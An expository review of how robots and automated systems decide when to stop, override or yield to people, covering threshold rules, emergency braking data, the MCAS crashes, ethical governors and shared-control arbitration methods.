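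Repeating a check helps only if the errors are independent. If σ is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.5, three independent checks would all miss the dangerous command 0.4% of the time. But a robot that has mistaken a child for a large doll will probably make the same mistake each time, so repeating the check adds little.

Repeated checks also make a robot keep switching decisions when the risk is near the cut-off. Suppose a robot checks ten times a second while carrying the oil, and the true risk is exactly at the cut-off. If the errors are independent, each estimate is equally likely to fall on either side, however small the noise is. The robot then switches between stopping and moving about five times a second, which is likely to spill the oil. The wheeled robot that kept switching between two proxies heading for a hole had a similar problem.

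The usual way to keep a robot from switching rapidly between stopping and resuming is to use two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. A robot could stop when its risk estimate rises above 0.6 and resume only when it falls below 0.4. If the true risk is 0.5 and the estimate's standard deviation is 0.05, an estimate has to be off by two standard deviations to change the decision, which happens in about 2.3% of checks. The robot then switches about once every four seconds, instead of five times a second with a single threshold.

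The drawback is that, between the two levels, the robot keeps moving if it was already moving and stays still if it had stopped. The upper level should therefore be the one derived from the relative harm of misses and needless stops, and the lower level should sit below it. For example, the robot could stop at an estimated risk of 0.09 and resume at 0.05. The gap then causes extra needless stops but no extra misses.

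### Testing a gate with simulated approvals

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested fixed rules on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. They put a governance layer between the robot's planner and its motors. The layer first checks whether the robot may use the requested skill, then compares the request with rules such as speed and force limits and forbidden zones. It can allow, modify or deny the request, or refer it to a person. A separate monitor watches the action once it has started.

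In the simulated space that the robot shared with people, medium- and high-risk actions needed human approval, which the program simulated by granting or withholding it at random. The software layer blocked every request that lacked approval, and when the researchers removed this gate, every such request went through. Qin and colleagues state that they tested the gate and not the quality of human judgement. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a supervisor would approve the right requests, or would still be reading them after dozens of prompts.

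Across 1,000 trials, the layer blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised requests and none of the 493 authorised ones. Qin and colleagues attribute the lack of needless refusals to the simulation, which clearly separated what was allowed from what was not, and they expect some in real use. The 17 misses depended on context, as when the robot requested a skill in a setting where the rules did not permit it. A comparison system that checked every request a second time, with force and speed limits 10–15% stricter, caught exactly the same share, since stricter limits don't help when the problem is where the robot is or whether it has permission.

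The monitor did worse, detecting 61% of the violations that arose during an action and only 25% of the cases in which a person came too close. The 25% figure reflects a threshold setting more than the monitor's ability to sense people. The monitor checked for nearby people only where its sensitivity was above 0.7, which was true in just one of four simulated environments, and the trials were spread evenly across the four.

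Qin and colleagues then varied the monitor's sensitivity from 0 to 1. Detection rose from 0% to 96%, and the share of violations after which the robot continued unsafely fell from 80% to zero. They call this a trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, but their published results for these settings don't include false alarms, so the highest setting looks best on every measure. The results were also largely built into the simulation, because the monitor detected each violation with a probability equal to its sensitivity. On a real robot, the sensitivity would be set by a cut-off on noisy sensor readings, and raising the sensitivity would make the robot stop more often when there was no violation.

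If the layer crashes, the robot halts. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this cautious default can cause failures when time is critical. It would also make a robot stop moving beside the child with the oil.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking has the largest field record of any threshold rule. The car's sensors monitor the road ahead, and AAA (2024), the American motoring organisation, says the onboard computer triggers the brakes when specific risk parameters are met. The car then overrides the driver. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the system brakes if the driver hasn't, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently.

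Automatic braking systems in cars commonly brake when the time to collision falls below a cut-off. This time is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car doing 20 metres per second has two seconds left when it is 40 metres from a stationary vehicle.

The right cut-off depends on speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, which is about what a dry road allows, the car must start braking at least v/16 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second. That is 0.8 seconds at 30 mph and 2.5 seconds at 90 mph. With the 30 mph cut-off, a car doing 90 would still be travelling at more than 70 mph when it hit. With the 90 mph cut-off, a car doing 30 would brake hard 34 metres from an obstacle when it needs only 11 to stop,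 and many drivers at that distance would be about to brake or change lanes anyway.

Drivers can usually cancel automatic emergency braking by pressing the accelerator hard or steering away. The UN regulation on emergency braking in cars, which applies in Europe but not in the United States, requires carmakers to let the driver interrupt the braking with a deliberate action like these. But with only a second or so before the predicted collision, hardly anyone could notice an unwanted stop, decide that it was wrong and react. The override mostly helps drivers who are already steering round the obstacle, because the system can treat their steering as a sign that they have seen it.

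The newest estimates of the benefits of emergency braking come from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA. The study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 US states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%). The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal injuries. PARTS suggests that the last figure is lower partly because the worst crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not designed to handle.

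The technology has also improved, from a 45.5% reduction in cars of model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in those of 2021–2023. But the version that brakes for pedestrians and cyclists reduced injury crashes with them by only 8.5%, with a plausible range of 3.6% to 13.2%. That is discouraging for household robots, which mostly have to avoid hitting people.

PARTS knew which cars had emergency braking but not whether it was switched on, so the estimates include cars whose drivers had turned it off and probably understate what a working system achieves. But every car with emergency braking also had a forward collision warning, so in some of the avoided crashes the driver braked after the warning and didn't have to be overridden. The study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the automatic braking.

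Nobody has measured needless braking nearly as well. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* to give major carmakers until September 2031, instead of 2029, to meet a stricter standard for emergency braking. The standard requires systems to work at up to 90 mph, and in preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked in the announcement for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The request suggests that the agency knows less about these harms than about the standard's benefits, which it had projected when it finalised the standard as at least 360 lives saved and 24,000 injuries prevented a year.

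To meet the standard's requirement on false activations, a car must drive over a steel plate in the road, and between two parked cars, without adding more than a modest amount of braking. Because the tests cover only those objects in those positions, passing them is weak evidence of how often the car will brake unnecessarily over millions of miles of ordinary driving.

The remaining evidence comes from complaints and recalls, mostly about trucks, which the standard for cars doesn't cover. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports on an investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks that NHTSA opened in 2023. The agency had reviewed hundreds of reports of false activations, including 24 that involved a crash, 13 with an alleged injury and one with a death. Truckers have also told regulators that shadows from overpasses and guardrails on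 curves set off the brakes, according to Land Line. These reports can't establish how often false activations occur, because the number of miles driven is unknown and drivers may not report a harmless jolt.

Complaints about "phantom braking" in Teslas should be counted separately from complaints about emergency braking. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports that NHTSA found the slowdowns happened under cruise control and other driver assistance and were unrelated to emergency braking.

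Researchers know the benefit of emergency braking to within a percentage point for ordinary rear-end crashes, but they know very little about its main drawback. Choosing the best threshold for braking requires weighing one against the other. The large fall in injuries makes it very likely that the systems in cars do more good than harm, but carmakers can't use it to work out whether braking slightly earlier or later would be better.

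The Paccar recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks involves a different kind of fault. The radar software failed to save its settings and fell back on a default that placed the radar further to the left than it really was, so slow or stationary objects in the left lane could appear to be in the truck's path. Paccar estimated that only 0.1% of the trucks had the defect and knew of no injuries. The cut-off in those trucks may have been sensible, but the measurement was wrong in the same direction every time, so taking a second reading or using separate on and off levels would not correct it.

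### MCAS and one faulty sensor

The same kind of fault destroyed two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used a threshold rule. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too large while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

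The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that it was already miscalibrated when mechanics installed it. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The captain countered it with the electric trim switches on his control wheel. That stopped MCAS, but it could act again five seconds after he released the switches, and the sensor still read too high. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

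A single wrong intervention by MCAS would have been survivable. But each time the captain overrode it, MCAS treated the next high reading as a new event. The rule did not count how often a pilot had overridden it. A robot would be following much the same logic if it let go of a person's wrist when they pulled away, then grabbed it again five seconds later.

Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise an unwanted activation and stop it. They could stop it permanently by cutting power to the stabiliser's motors, as the crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had done before landing safely. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. On the accident flights, the pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with a shaking control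 column and conflicting speed and altitude warnings.

The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the rule. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't counter it by pulling on the control column. Comparing the sensors guards against a bad measurement, and the other changes limit the damage if MCAS still acts on one.

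MCAS can reasonably switch off when its sensors disagree, because pilots can fly a MAX without it. But if the kitchen robot's two cameras disagree about whether a child is on the floor, ignoring both would mean carrying the oil as though the floor were empty. The robot should instead leave the pan on the stove, with the burner off, until someone has checked the floor.

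## Rules that adapt to experience and to the person

A fixed cut-off stays the same even if the robot has spilled oil twice this month or its owner has overridden its last ten refusals. Adaptive rules respond to such facts by changing one of three things. They can move the cut-off, so that a robot that has spilled oil refuses at a lower estimated risk. They can change the weights on competing values, such as a patient's health and her right to refuse a pill. Or they can vary the strength of the intervention, so that a robot helping someone carry a pan nudges it away from a child instead of wrenching it aside.

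### A cut-off that tightens after harm

Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots applies the same rules after an attack has gone wrong as it did before. His team added a second component, the ethical adaptor, to respond to such mistakes. The adaptor tracks a number that grows during a mission. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner call this number guilt in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, though they stress that the robot doesn't feel any. As the number grows, the robot loses the use of its weapons, the most destructive first.

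After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. It then compares this with the governor's forecast. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, guilt increases by:

a × (β − θ), where β = σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + τ

Here β is the severity of the incident and θ is a threshold set at the start of the mission. The scaling factor a is between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions. The four n's count different harms, each with its own weight σ, and τ reflects criticism from the operator. Each noncombatant casualty has a weight of 1. Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance justified have a weight of 50, and excessive damage to civilian buildings has a weight of 25. Friendly casualties have infinite weight, so one is enough to disarm the robot.

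In one simulated mission, an uncrewed helicopter drops a guided bomb after forecasting no civilian harm. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. Both kinds of excess count as one unit, a is 0.75, and θ and τ play no part, so guilt rises by:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

That is above the cut-off for bombs, so the helicopter has to use missiles for its next attack. When that attack also kills more noncombatants than forecast, guilt reaches its maximum of 100 and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still fly reconnaissance.

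The robot's guilt level never falls during a mission. The restriction stays until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator explicitly takes responsibility for overriding it. Arkin and colleagues wanted the robot to learn new prohibitions from that review, but they had not built this part.

The adaptor learns only after damage because it responds to the gap between observed and forecast damage. A bomb that narrowly misses a bus adds nothing to the robot's guilt, although it may reveal as much about the robot's aim as one that hits. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin describes the problem the adaptor addresses as moral luck, where an acceptable decision can still turn out badly, but the adaptor learns only from the bad outcomes and not from the near misses. A kitchen robot could do better by recording how close the oil came to the rim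 on each trip and slowing down before any spilled.

It also makes sense for the adaptor to respond to unexpected harm. The cut-off derived earlier depends on how bad each of the two errors is and applies to the true risk, so a spill is no reason to move it. But if harm keeps exceeding the robot's forecasts, the forecasts are too low, and lowering the cut-off compensates for that. The scaling factor fits this reasoning badly, because the same mistake would add 77 points on an unimportant mission and 38.5 on an important one, although the forecasts were equally wrong. On the important mission, the robot could make that mistake three times instead of twice before losing all its weapons. Arkin and colleagues chose all these values arbitrarily and tested the adaptor only in simulation, as a proof of concept.

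Guilt that only rises may suit a mission that lasts a few hours, but not a household robot that works for years. If one small surprise a month added 5 points, the robot would reach 100 after 20 months and refuse everything from then on. If guilt also faded by 10% a month, it would level off at 50, and mistakes at that rate would never stop the robot. Designers would have to decide how frequent mistakes must be before the robot stops.

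### Weighing wellbeing against autonomy

When a patient refuses her pills, even a perfect forecast of the consequences may not settle how much a robot should insist. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a care robot that reminds an elderly resident to take her medication. She puts off the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the medicine. It can remind her again, record the missed dose in a log that a care worker reads several times a week, or report it to the care worker at once.

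Virtue ethics judges actions largely by the character they express. The robot's "character" consists of three adjustable numbers that set how much it values the resident's wellbeing, how much it values her autonomy, and how willing it is to take risks. The robot also has two rules, to obey the resident and to report a dose that she acknowledged but didn't take. It can break a rule only if stored expert judgements on similar cases support doing so and the result fits its character.

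The robot scores each option for autonomy and wellbeing on a scale from −1 to 1. Recording a missed dose scores 0.5 for autonomy and reporting it scores −0.7, while each further reminder reduces autonomy more than the last. The wellbeing score depends on the medicine and on how many doses the resident has already missed, information that *ff4ERA*'s physical-harm score lacked. For a painkiller, the published formula gives recording a wellbeing score of about −0.52 if she has missed no earlier doses and −0.77 if she has missed two. Reporting scores about 0.52 and 0.77 in the same two cases.

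Character then limits how much wellbeing the robot may give up to respect her autonomy. If its preference for wellbeing is C out of 10, it rejects any option whose wellbeing score is below (C − 10)/10. If C is 4, the limit is −0.6, so the robot can record the first missed painkiller (−0.52) but not the third (−0.77). With C at 2 it could record both, and with C at 6 it could record neither. These values of C are illustrative, and recording must also pass separate tests for autonomy and risk.

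Ramanayake and Nallur gave four robots different characters and asked two ethicists to rate their behaviour from 1 to 5. The robots differed most over the third missed painkiller, where the stored expert judgements favoured recording it:

| Robot's character | What it did | Ethicists' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Recorded the missed dose | 4 and 4 |
| Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Kept reminding her | 3 and 3 |
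| Moderate on all three | Kept reminding her | 3 and 2 |
| Favours wellbeing, accepts risk | Reported it | 3 and 4 |

The moderate robot did worst. Its concern for wellbeing ruled out recording the dose and its concern for autonomy ruled out reporting it, so it kept nagging her. It got stuck because each value could veto an action. A robot that added up weighted scores would be less likely to get stuck, because it could give up a little more of one value to gain a lot of another.

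All four robots reported a missed dose of insulin, which can be fatal, at the first opportunity. Character made no difference because the expert judgements agreed with the rule. That restriction on character is sensible, but all the judgements came from one practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care. The ratings are also weak evidence that the robots behaved well, because the ethicists took each robot's character and rules into account. One ethicist marked down both autonomy-focused robots for reporting a third missed dose of blood-pressure medicine, having expected robots with that character to overrule the expert.

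The robot doesn't learn its character, so staff have to set it for each care home or resident. Ramanayake and Nallur argue that this is easier than writing new rules for every place, and cite an estimate that a self-driving car guided by a rule book would need nearly 200 rules to suit one locality. However, no character would make the robot report a missed painkiller but be more lenient about blood-pressure medicine, because a stronger preference for wellbeing makes it stricter about both.

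### A governor between patient and caregiver

For care, Arkin's group instead kept the priorities fixed and adapted some of the cut-offs to the patient. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, so caregivers may misread her feelings and treat her with less respect. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator*, Shim and Arkin designed a robot that watches therapy sessions and intervenes when they go wrong. Their earlier governor could only permit or block an attack, but the robot's governor chooses among interventions, such as speaking to the patient.

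Four of the robot's six rules concern a patient who yells, swears, interrupts or goes quiet for too long. A fifth applies if she leaves her seat before the session ends, and the last applies if she or the caregiver is in danger. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), the robot could put the patient's safety ahead of its other obligations when several things happened at once.

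To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes and intervenes if she stays well above it for some time. Parkinson's often softens the voice, so a cut-off set for most people would miss a quiet patient's anger. Suppose the margin is 15 decibels. A patient who averages 50 decibels would trigger the rule at 65, but someone who arrives angry and averages 70 could shout at up to 85 decibels before the robot responded. The safety rule also varies by patient, because it uses a list of risks drawn from her medical history and her doctor's instructions.

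The published evaluation tested people's opinions of the robot, not its effect on care. Shim, in *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes interviews in which people aged 60 or older watched recordings of the robot's interventions. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) reports that participants considered the safety intervention the most appropriate. It also notes that the robot in the videos always addressed the patient, never the caregiver. That is a serious flaw in a robot meant to protect the patient's dignity, since the caregiver can be the one behaving badly.

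IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers* reports that the researchers also wanted to make the robot's wording less accusatory and use physiological data to detect emotions more accurately. Arkin told Weng that his team had extended the adaptor from guilt to shame, embarrassment and empathy. The robot would use its estimates of these emotions to give subtle non-verbal cues early, so that the governor would need to step in only when something seriously inappropriate happened.

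### Correcting a command gradually

The same preference for early, mild intervention has led to a new kind of safety filter, a controller that changes a person's command only as far as needed to keep the system within safe states. Conventional filters often wait until the last moment and then take over completely. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that makes smaller corrections sooner and was tested on people driving in a racing simulator.

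Both types of filter use a safety value, V. This is the smallest gap between the car and the nearest danger, either the edge of the track or another car, that would occur if the car were driven as safely as possible from now on. If V is positive, the car can still avoid an accident. A second quantity, Q, is the same gap if the driver's current action comes first and the safest driving follows. The last-moment filter leaves the driver alone until V falls to zero, then replaces the whole command with the safest action available. The human-centred filter instead requires every action to satisfy:

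Q ≥ γV, with γ = 0.7

Among the actions that pass, the filter aims to choose the one closest to what the driver did. Suppose V is 2 metres, so the action must preserve a gap of at least 1.4 metres. The filter leaves the driver's steering alone if it would preserve 1.6 metres, but if it would preserve only 1 metre, the filter adjusts it just enough to reach 1.4. If V then falls to 1.4, the next action must preserve 0.98 metres, so the gap can keep shrinking but never reaches zero. The correction is still fast by human standards, because the filter runs 30 times a second and could let V fall from 2 metres to about 6 centimetres in a third of a second.

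The filter compares 2,000 blends of the driver's command and the safest action. Of the blends that pass the safety check, it picks the one with the largest human authority weight, or alpha, which is the person's share of the final command. With the last-moment filter, alpha is 1 until the last safe moment and then drops to 0. Oh and colleagues had also tried searching all possible actions, but the results weren't safe enough because the neural network that estimates Q makes mistakes. The mathematical guarantee that the car stays safe holds only if those estimates are right.

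They tested the filter on 83 people, of whom 29 drove with it, 29 with the last-moment filter and 25 with neither. Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten under the assigned condition and five more without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told everyone that they might receive assistance, so that expecting help would not favour one group. They counted failures, measured how much the filters changed the drivers' commands and how jerkily the cars moved, and asked participants about control, smoothness and satisfaction.

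| Measure | Human-centred filter vs no filter | Human-centred vs last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Significantly stronger |
| Smoothness | No significant difference | Significantly better |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

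The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its average change to the driver's command was 40% smaller, so drivers felt more in control with it. Small corrections would have another benefit when a robot helps a person carry hot oil, because a sudden jerk can itself cause a spill.

Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter improves safety without compromising agency or comfort. The comparison with the last-moment filter supports the design well, but the comparison with unassisted driving is weaker evidence. Unassisted drivers reported the strongest feeling of control on average, and with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of that feeling. The simulator's seat didn't move, so participants could not feel the jerks that would make a real passenger uncomfortable.

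The final session tested whether people came to depend on the filters. Lap times got worse in both assisted groups once the help stopped, and both groups ended up slightly slower than the unassisted group. The difference was not significant, but the researchers consider over-reliance a real possibility. People can't learn from mistakes that a filter prevents, which matters if they sometimes have to drive without it.

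The strength of the correction can also adapt to the driver. In tests with an automated driver, a higher γ made the ride smoother but took more control away. After trying the filter themselves, the researchers chose one γ for everyone in the study, but a designer could let each person adjust it.

### Yielding to the person's goal

*From Shared Control to Symbiosis* (Varga, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) simulates automation that gives up its own goal to agree with a human about where to go, whereas a safety filter only limits the human's commands. A simulated human and an automatic controller jointly steer a point towards goals 0.6 units apart, and the final command is the average of their two commands (alpha = 0.5). If neither goal changes, the commands eventually cancel out, and the published settings leave the point about 0.25 units from the human's goal and 0.35 from the automation's.

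A conflict-aware mediator resolves this deadlock. It calculates a conflict index, c, between 0 and 1, which rises when the two commands point in opposite directions or differ greatly in size. Every 0.025 seconds, the automation moves its goal towards the human's:

new goal = (1 − λ) × old goal + λ × human's goal, with λ = 0.02c

When conflict is near its maximum, each step reduces the distance between the goals by 2%, so the distance halves in about 0.9 seconds. In the simulation, the goals converged and the conflict disappeared. The published formula for c probably contains a misprint, because it cannot give a value below 0.5, while the paper's graphs show the index falling to zero. A minus sign in front of the first term would fix it.

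The robot should yield when the two goals are equally safe, such as when a person guiding its arm wants the pan at the left end of the table and the robot was heading for the right. But if the person is pulling the pan over the child while the robot is steering around her, the two commands conflict in the same way, so the robot gives up the safe route. The stronger the conflict, the faster it yields. The index then falls to zero, which counts as success, even though the pan is reaching the child.

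The mediator can't distinguish these cases because it measures agreement, not danger. The model assumes the automation has access to the human's goal and includes no check on whether that goal is safe. Varga and colleagues describe a worker whose preferred path keeps causing a collision while the automation's path avoids it. They expect a mediator to resolve that conflict by avoiding the collision, but the rule they simulated would move the automation's goal towards the worker's.

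A robot could instead yield to the nearest safe version of the person's goal. It would let the person choose either end of the table but keep steering round the child. A safety filter could enforce that limit after the robot's and the person's goals had converged. The robot would still need to recognise the hazard. If it can't tell whether a disagreement is about danger or preference, it should slow down and ask. Varga and colleagues have not yet tested their mediator on people, who may change their goals when they feel resistance from the robot.

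### Drift, manipulation and certification

Adaptive rules can drift, meaning that their behaviour gradually changes in ways nobody intended. Suppose a kitchen robot raises its cut-off after carrying oil past the child 30 times without a spill. If each trip has a 2% risk, there is a 55% chance that all 30 will go well, so the robot will probably become less careful although the danger is the same. It would take about 300 trips without a spill to be 95% confident that the risk per trip was below 1%. Severe harms are usually rare, so robots get little useful feedback about them.

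People can also manipulate a rule that learns from them. If a robot refuses less readily each time its owner overrides it, an owner who wants the oil moved only has to keep insisting. Cut-offs that depend on trust in the person and running estimates of how likely a supervisor is to take control have a similar weakness, because someone can behave well until the robot becomes less cautious. The ethical adaptor can be manipulated in the opposite way. Criticism from friendly personnel increases its guilt value, so false complaints could disarm a robot that had done nothing wrong.

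Adaptive rules are also harder to certify, because a rule that a regulator tests before sale may behave differently a month later. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that a robot that learns from its surroundings may pick up unethical behaviour, and that it would need extensive testing in simulation after each such change. Arkin told Weng that his team had kept machine learning out of the military robot in the field, for fear that it would generalise about what counted as a target. He considered learning after a mission acceptable, since people could check the results before the robot went out again.

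One reply is to limit how far a rule can adapt. In the human-centred filter, γ can take any value from 0 to just below 1 without affecting the theoretical safety guarantee. A regulator could therefore approve the whole range and let each driver choose a setting within it, although the neural network would still need testing across that range. The adaptor only removes permissions, so if the robot's initial permissions are acceptable, its later ones will not allow any attack that the regulator hadn't already considered. That argument applies less well to a household robot, for which stopping can be dangerous.

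Designers can also set fixed limits that no experience, preference or argument can change. A care robot might always report missed insulin, whatever its character. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot has no such limit, because it reports missed insulin only while its stored expert judgements support the rule, and staff can edit those judgements. A kitchen robot could learn its owner's preferred routes and speeds but never carry hot oil within a metre of a child. Like any fixed threshold, that limit would block some harmless trips, and the robot would have to keep watching for the child after setting off.

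## Probabilistic arbitration between human and robot commands

Varga and colleagues assumed that their mediator had access to the person's goal, but a real robot usually has to infer it from the person's actions. In probabilistic arbitration, the robot assigns a probability to each possible goal and estimates how far it can trust those probabilities. It then either mixes its own command with the person's or chooses one action that works well across those goals.

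Most of this research concerns people who steer a robot arm with a joystick or keyboard, which can give a paralysed person a way to reach for things. Steering is slow because an arm has six or seven joints and a joystick moves it in only two or three directions at a time. A robot that infers early that the person wants a cup can do most of the reaching, but if it guesses wrong, the person has to steer against it.

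### Inferring the goal

Suppose a person is steering an arm that holds the pan of oil, and the robot has two places on its list where the pan might go, the table and the sink. After each movement, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal:

P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) × P(goal) / P(movement)

P(movement) is the numerator summed over all the goals on the list. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) uses a common model for P(movement | goal), in which people move fairly efficiently towards what they want. The probability of a movement falls exponentially with the extra cost it adds to reaching the goal. If cost is simply distance, the probability is roughly proportional to e^(−β × detour), where β reflects how closely the robot expects people to follow the shortest route.

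Let β be 0.1 per centimetre, and let both goals start at 50%. The person moves the pan 20 cm, which adds 2 cm to the shortest route to the table and 16 cm to the shortest route to the sink. The likelihoods are e^(−0.2) = 0.82 for the table and e^(−1.6) = 0.20 for the sink, so:

P(table) = (0.82 × 0.5) / (0.82 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.80

A second movement like the first raises this to 94%, and a third raises it to more than 98%.

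The robot must count only the person's inputs as evidence. Otherwise, if it carried the pan towards the table because the table seemed likely, it would treat its own movement as further evidence that the person wanted the table. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) identified this feedback loop in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* and excluded the robot's actions from the update.

### Setting the human's share

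The simplest way to use the inferred goal is linear blending, which takes a weighted average of the two commands:

u = α u(human) + (1 − α) u(robot)

Here α is the human authority weight, as before. Researchers have set it in three main ways.

One rule sets the person's share at α = min(1, d/D), where d is the distance to the most likely goal and D is the distance beyond which the robot doesn't help. If D is 50 cm and the pan is 20 cm from the table, α is 0.4. This rule works only for goals that are places, and once the robot has picked a goal, the rule doesn't account for how well the person's steering fits that goal.

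Another rule uses the probability of the most likely goal, P. Zurek and colleagues tested a version in which the human's share with two goals is α = 2(1 − P). In the example above, this share falls from 1 to 0.4 after the first movement and to 0.11 after the second.

That rule fails badly when the person wants something that isn't on the robot's list. Suppose they are taking the pan to a windowsill. After half a metre of steering, they have made a 30 cm detour if the goal was the table and a 60 cm detour if it was the sink. The movement is unlikely under either goal, with likelihoods of about 0.05 for the table and 0.0025 for the sink. But Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with each other, so the table gets a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0025), or 95%. The person's share drops below 0.1 and the robot pulls the pan towards the table.

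Zurek and colleagues' own rule, which they call situational confidence, asks how well the likeliest goal explains the person's input in absolute terms. Instead of fixing β in advance, the robot estimates it for each goal:

β = tk / (2(λ + extra cost)), and then α = min(1, 1/β)

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in each command, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite. After ten steps of three-dimensional commands, tk is 30. If λ plus the extra cost is 3, β is 5 and the person's share is 0.2. If the person has wandered far from any efficient route and that sum is 30, β is 0.5 and they keep full control.

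In a simulation where the arm moved efficiently towards an unlisted goal, the probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, which would have left the person with no control, whereas the confidence rule would have left them in full control. Zurek and colleagues then had 11 people, most with technical backgrounds, steer a simulated arm by keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the confidence rule did about as well as distance-based blending and better than no help. For unlisted tasks, it required significantly less effort and led to smaller errors than distance-based blending, and was about as good as no help. Participants also demonstrated each new task five times so the robot could learn it and assist later.

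Performance measures can be misleading. In a pouring task that wasn't on the list, distance-based blending scored best for efficient motion, apparently because it steered people smoothly to the wrong place and stopped them from pouring.

Under the confidence rule, an assistive robot could withdraw its help from the people who need it most, because, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, a very unsteady person attempting a familiar task can look like someone attempting a new one. Returning control is also a questionable default when someone could get hurt. If an adult is about to swing the pan over the child's head, the movement may match none of the robot's known goals, and the rule would then give the adult full control.

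### How two safe commands make a dangerous one

Even when the robot has inferred the right goal, blending can produce a command that neither party would choose. Suppose the person and the robot both want the pan on the table, and the child is sitting directly in the way. In (sideways, forward) coordinates, the person steers diagonally left with (−1, 1) and the robot steers diagonally right with (1, 1). With α = 0.5, the blend is (0, 1), which goes straight at the child.

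Moderately unequal weights don't fix this. The sideways part of the blend is 1 − 2α, so if the pan must move at least 0.4 metres sideways for every metre forward to clear the child, any α between 0.3 and 0.7 causes a collision. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) call this the disagreement dilemma and credit the underlying point to earlier work by Trautman. A safety filter could catch the bad blend, but it would then have to choose by itself which side of the child to pass.

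### One action for all the goals

Javdani and colleagues avoid committing to a single goal. Their method, hindsight optimisation, calculates what each action would cost under every goal and weights those costs by the goals' probabilities:

expected cost of action a = Σ P(g) × Q(a, g)

Here Q(a, g) is the cost of taking action a now and then acting optimally for goal g. Suppose the person might want the pan at the left or the right end of the table, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the costs are as follows:

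| Action | Cost if the goal is left | Cost if the goal is right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Left | 8 | 14 | 10.4 |
| Right | 14 | 8 | 11.6 |

The robot moves forward because that helps with both goals. It would turn left only once the probability of the left end passed 67%. A robot that waited until it was confident about one goal would offer little or no help in the meantime.

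The name comes from the method's assumption that the robot will learn the real goal at the next step, a shortcut used because calculating the optimal action is generally intractable. Under this assumption, the robot has no reason to reduce its uncertainty, so it never asks questions. Javdani and colleagues consider this suitable for someone who is steering constantly, since each input provides new information and frequent questions would be annoying. It suits the kitchen less well, because asking whether the person has seen the child could prevent a burn.

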